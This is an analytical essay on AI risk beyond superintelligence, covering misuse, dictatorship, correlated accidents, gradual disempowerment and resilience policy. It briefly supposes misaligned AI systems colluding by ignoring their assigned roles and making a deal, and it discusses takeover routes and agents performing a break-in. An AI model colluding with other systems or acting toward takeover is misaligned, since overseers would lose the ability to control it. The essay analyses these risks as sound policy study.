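An AI's lack of money, allies and legal standing may make a takeover seem far-fetched, but it is a much weaker reason to think that nobody could use AI to kill a great many people. Governing a country takes the daily cooperation of officials, soldiers, taxpayers and many others, any of whom can refuse. Someone who only wants to do damage, such as an arsonist, needs to succeed only once and needs nobody's cooperation afterward. An AI used by a terrorist would not need aims of its own, and Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse and accidents as a route to catastrophe separate from misaligned superintelligence.

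Premise 4 also limits what people do with AI, but its best-known defenders don't apply it to attacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organizations adopt AI. How much harm depends on what they call the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI will affect jobs slowly but is far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Thompson's position is consistent, because slow adoption by employers doesn't protect people from terrorists.

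### Biological weapons

The best evidence that AI adds little to this danger comes from a laboratory experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

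On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models did well on written biology tests, but access to them didn't make beginners competent in the laboratory. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

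So few people finished, however, that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Partial progress is more informative, and AI seemed to help a little with it. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without. After the trial, the researchers chose a statistical model that combined all five tasks. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range (0.74 to 2.62) is also compatible with no benefit.

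The trial also leaves out well-funded groups with trained staff, who may matter most. Beginners are numerous, but they are so far from being able to make a weapon that even doubling their chances might change little. Well-funded groups are much closer. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with its own scientists, tried to make biological weapons and failed. Skeptics can fairly cite this as evidence that the work is very hard. But if such a group fails because it lacks a few rare experts, an AI that could replace those experts would remove the obstacle.

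Anthropic uses almost exactly that test. It says a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and "CB-2" capabilities if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, it reached the same uncertain judgment about the next version.

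These are a developer's own judgments rather than findings from a controlled trial, and researchers don't appear to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The judgments concern newer models and, in the June warning, more capable attackers, so they don't contradict Hong and colleagues. The evidence suggests that AI gave beginners little practical help in 2025 and that nobody outside the companies knows how much it could now help a skilled team.

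The June warning also applied only to a model without safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class, it set the filters so cautiously that they sometimes block harmless requests. An attacker would have to get around the filters or find an unprotected model of similar ability. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, safeguards on the leading models delay this kind of misuse more than they prevent it.

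### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, so the practical difficulties that held back the participants in the trial offer little protection against one. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, people could use Claude Fable 5 to do serious damage in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a "High" model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open up entirely new ones. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only seven months earlier. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities.

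A rating like this describes what a model could do, which doesn't show that attackers have used it that way. Kapoor and Narayanan also have a good historical reason to doubt that superhuman hacking ability must lead to disaster. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software many unusual inputs to expose flaws, have found far more flaws than unaided people could. Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim the change was painless. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

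Unlike fuzzers, AI agents can also plan and carry out a break-in, as they did at Hugging Face. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone installs the fix. A large software company might do that within a day, but a small hospital with two technicians and old equipment could take months. The slow adoption described in premise 4 makes this danger worse. If criminals start using a new model within a week and hospitals take three years to adopt the matching defenses, the criminals have an advantage for nearly all of that time.

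Most cyberattacks would fall far short of ending civilization. A skeptic who claims only that AI will not cause human extinction can accept everything above, but that claim is much weaker than the claim that AI is safe.

### People who already have power

An AI could satisfy the first three premises completely and still be very useful to a dictator. It could have no aims of its own, do exactly what its owner asks, and never try to persuade anyone or exceed its permissions.

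Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence on soldiers, police and officials is one of the main things that keep governments responsive to their people. Automated forces would obey an order to fire on a crowd unless their designers had built them to refuse. AI surveillance could also identify the organizers of a protest before it began.

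MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI itself. Better methods of keeping AI obedient would reduce the risk of an AI takeover but could increase the risk of a human one, because an owner who trusts the system needs fewer of the people who might have objected. The paper recommends spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries and making sure that many parties keep access to the best AI.

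A skeptic could answer that bottlenecks slow dictators down too. That is true of robot soldiers, which have to be manufactured, but much less true of surveillance, because many governments already have the cameras and phone records and lack only enough people to go through them. Citizens would have AI as well, but a chatbot that helps someone write a leaflet would do little to counter a system that reads everybody's messages. A company whose chatbot half the country consults would have a milder form of the same advantage.

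Some people who dismiss superintelligence still think AI can cause harm. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence but holds that pursuing it can still be harmful. Swoboda and colleagues describe a related "argument from human frailty", according to which AI is dangerous only in combination with human recklessness, malice or bad judgment, so there is little need to study superintelligence. They reply that society can work on both problems, and that finding out which human failings matter most may require studying the extreme cases. Whoever is right about research priorities, the frailty argument doesn't support the claim that AI is safe, because if it is correct, serious danger remains even if superintelligence never arrives.

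### Rare accidents

Suppose that each task an AI agent performs has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Someone who tries the agent a few hundred times will almost certainly conclude that it is harmless. But over a million independent tasks, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Over 100,000 tasks it is about 10%, and over five million it is more than 99%. A popular agent could perform that many tasks in a few days.

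The calculation assumes that one task's outcome has no effect on the next, which is not quite realistic. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify claiming that their AI is safe, notes that developers would probably respond to a failed attempt to cause a catastrophe by watching similar systems more closely. Later attempts would then be less likely to succeed, and the total risk would be lower than 63%.

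On the other hand, copies of the same model share the same weaknesses. In the extreme case, they all fail or all work depending on a single hidden flaw. The chance of any failure is then still one in a million, but a failure would affect a million tasks at once. The average number of failures is one, the same as if the copies failed independently. Shared flaws replace scattered accidents, which people can learn from one at a time, with a rare event that may be too large to recover from.

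*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that rare, very large losses could come to account for most of the expected cost of AI agents, in which case selling more policies would increase an insurer's risk instead of spreading it. For example, if agents cause $10 million of damage in an ordinary year, and each year also carries a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss, the rare loss adds $100 million a year to the expected cost, ten times as much as the ordinary damage. Yet in 99 years out of 100, the records would show only the $10 million. A few years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that AI is safe.

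### Gradual disempowerment

Small changes can also add up without an accident of any kind. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improved only gradually and no system ever tried to take power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them on course partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought.
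3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The institutions affect one another, so trouble in one makes the others worse.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and perhaps cannot even keep themselves alive.

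The argument depends most on the second half of step 2, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments educate their citizens and give them rights partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. Harmful ideologies have also depended on people, since movements that ruin their followers tend to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems spread among themselves would not have that limit.

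Competition between firms and people's expectations both push toward this result, even if no one intends it. For example, students who expect AI to take over translation choose not to become translators, which leaves fewer people able to do the work and more reason to automate it.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people become richer but lose influence. To illustrate with invented growth rates, suppose that people direct 99% of all spending and AI systems 1%, and that spending by people grows 3% a year and spending by AI 15%. After about 42 years, AI systems would direct half of all spending, but people would be spending three and a half times as much as at the start, and this prosperity could hide their loss of influence. After 60 years, people's share would be down to 12%. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses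 outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

Governments could tax the AI businesses and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would solve the economic problem but create a political one. People would lose the influence they have as taxpayers and depend on the state for their income, which would give it power over them. The remedy would work only as long as the government continued to act in people's interests, and it would be under less pressure to do so.

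The scenario is compatible with all four premises. In it, nobody outwits anyone, AI acts only where people have asked it to, and the changes could take decades.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show societies sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow or reverse the slide, such as people organizing, changing their minds or refusing to use a technology. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who writes that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it, and argues that these scenarios assume people will walk through automatically.

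His criticism is fair as a judgment of how likely the scenario is. A country where most people had lost their jobs would hardly stay calm, and unions and new political parties would have millions of angry supporters. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and act together, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That influence could cause resistance to fail, but they don't show that it would.

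Their claim about human labor also has some exceptions. Retired people do little work, yet they are among the most influential voters in many democracies. Norway has remained democratic despite its vast oil revenues, although its democracy was well established before it found the oil. Laws and habits can evidently last for decades after the conditions that produced them are gone. It is unknown whether they could last that long if hardly anyone worked.

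Jedlička doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He thinks the most serious disruption may come from what people do because they expect very advanced AI, whether or not it is close. He compares AI's future to a bank run, in which a false rumor of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank because customers act on it. A government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centers, which could start a war even if the AI itself had hardly any influence.

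Gradual loss of control also exposes a gap in step 6 of the skeptical argument, which says only that something with little effect cannot do catastrophic harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats catastrophe and a permanent loss of human agency as separate outcomes, because slow institutional change could end human agency without a catastrophe. Ruling out catastrophe would therefore not be enough to show that AI is safe. The two can also be connected, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path on which many lesser disruptions weaken a society until an event it might once have survived destroys it.

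### Slow change

Companies began selling leaded gasoline in 1923, and some health experts warned against it almost at once. The United States started to phase it out only in the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. By then it had damaged the brains of children on every inhabited continent. The harm built up too slowly for any single year to look like an emergency, which probably made it easier for the industry to resist the evidence.

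Dan Williams, who describes himself as broadly sympathetic to skepticism about superintelligence, says the best skeptical arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. If they are right, AI will take longer to improve itself, superintelligence will be weaker and more uneven than predicted, and society will change more gradually. He adds that none of these arguments is decisive, so skeptics have to allow that the people they disagree with might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily when societies decide what to do.

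One of his reasons for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen. That is a good reason to think the biggest transformation in history is unlikely to arrive within a few years, but it doesn't give us reason to expect that the changes that do come will be good. If a change takes 40 years instead of four, people now at school will still live through it.

The AI Futures Project applies the same reasoning to Narayanan and Kapoor, who have given no date for what follows the period they describe. The project guesses that they have 50 to 100 years in mind, based on their comparison with the gap between industrialization and electrification. It replies that people regularly regret leaving distant problems alone, citing bacteria that resist almost all antibiotics after decades of careless prescribing. It accepts that early action is worth less when a danger is further away and harder to foresee.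 The argument makes a good case for cheap precautions now, but a weaker one for expensive measures, because the danger may look quite different when it arrives.

### Time, warnings and correction

Slow change has an advantage over fast change because it gives people more time to check whether a report is true and to listen to someone who disagrees. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century running ten times as fast, so that the 13-day Cuban missile crisis ends in 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

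If AI spreads slowly, institutions get some time to learn from its failures. When one city discovers that its new AI system wrongly rejects people's claims for housing support, other cities can avoid buying it. Early failures, such as the incidents of 2026, also show developers what to fix. If capable AI reached every city at once, they would all discover the same fault at the same time.

People can waste this time, as they did with leaded gasoline. They can also draw the wrong lesson from warnings. After five small failures that did little damage, one manager may conclude that the system needs better controls and another that its failures are harmless. Limited influence therefore makes safety easier to achieve, but people still have to use the time and the warnings to make the system safer.

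### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use the time to build resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also say that reducing uncertainty about AI should be a major policy goal. They argue that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, with the usual harms such as inequality.

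In their 2026 essay, they consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't causing the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They mainly criticize nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation works tolerably well for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, they argue, because the basic techniques are widely known and rivals catch up within months. A government that seriously tried to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models and decide who could use the others. It would need to tighten these controls with each advance, and a breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat them all.

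They also point out that governments have overreacted to information technology before. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The American government also restricted the export of encryption software, which later made online banking and shopping possible.

In cybersecurity, resilience means helping schools, hospitals and power companies find and repair flaws before attackers use them, and paying experts who report new flaws. In biology, it means screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking access to dangerous substances. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Together, they can stop more attacks than any one of them could alone. If each of four defenses stops 70% of attacks and they fail independently, fewer than 1% get past all four.

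The defenses' independence is doubtful if all four use the same AI model, since one flaw could then defeat them all. The AI Futures Project goes further, arguing that there is no defense if the attackers' and defenders' systems are both misaligned. It imagines American and Chinese systems ignoring their assigned roles and making a deal with each other. It compares ordinary security measures to a good password, which stops most criminals but would not stop a determined intelligence agency. This objection assumes AI far more powerful than the skeptical premises allow, and the project accepts that such controls might work indefinitely if AI never became that powerful.

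The two sides also disagree about how to treat a danger that may not exist. According to passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. The project replies that a global COVID-19 pandemic was speculative in the same sense in early March 2020, and that waiting for certainty was a mistake. The two examples differ in timing, because astronomers could expect an answer years before any impact, while the virus was already spreading as people argued. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach makes sense if research is likely to settle the question about AI well before the danger arrives, but it may not if AI improves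 faster than the research does.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has a more immediate weakness. It needs many agencies, companies and local governments to cooperate. The United States government has not been good at organizing that, and they call its record on resilience so far underwhelming. They warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience may later feel forced into the drastic measures it was supposed to make unnecessary. RAND, a policy research organization, gives governments a competitive reason to do better. It counts managing large-scale AI risk among five races between countries, because accidents and misuse reduce what a country gains from AI.

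Believing that AI is safe because its influence is limited could weaken these efforts. Many of the limits in premises 3 and 4 exist because people are cautious. Hospitals demand trials, banks restrict what software can do, and regulators take their time. When vaccination makes measles rare, some parents decide that their children don't need the vaccine, and measles returns. In the same way, a government that took AI's small effects as proof of safety might speed up approvals and stop paying for inspections, and managers might give their AI agents wider access. The evidence for limited influence would then be out of date, because it was gathered while the earlier precautions were in place.

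Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this mistake, since they want people to keep the limits in place. But their preference for wide access to AI raises a similar problem. The AI Futures Project doubts that wide access would make it easier for governments to respond to a crisis; a terrorist group's money, for example, would be harder to cut off in a world with thousands of cryptocurrencies than in one with a few large banks. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that emergency powers are also hard to undo, and they note that attacks with dynamite helped to justify an expansion of government surveillance. Still, a later government can repeal a restriction that proves unnecessary, whereas a developer can't take back an open-weight model once people have copied it.
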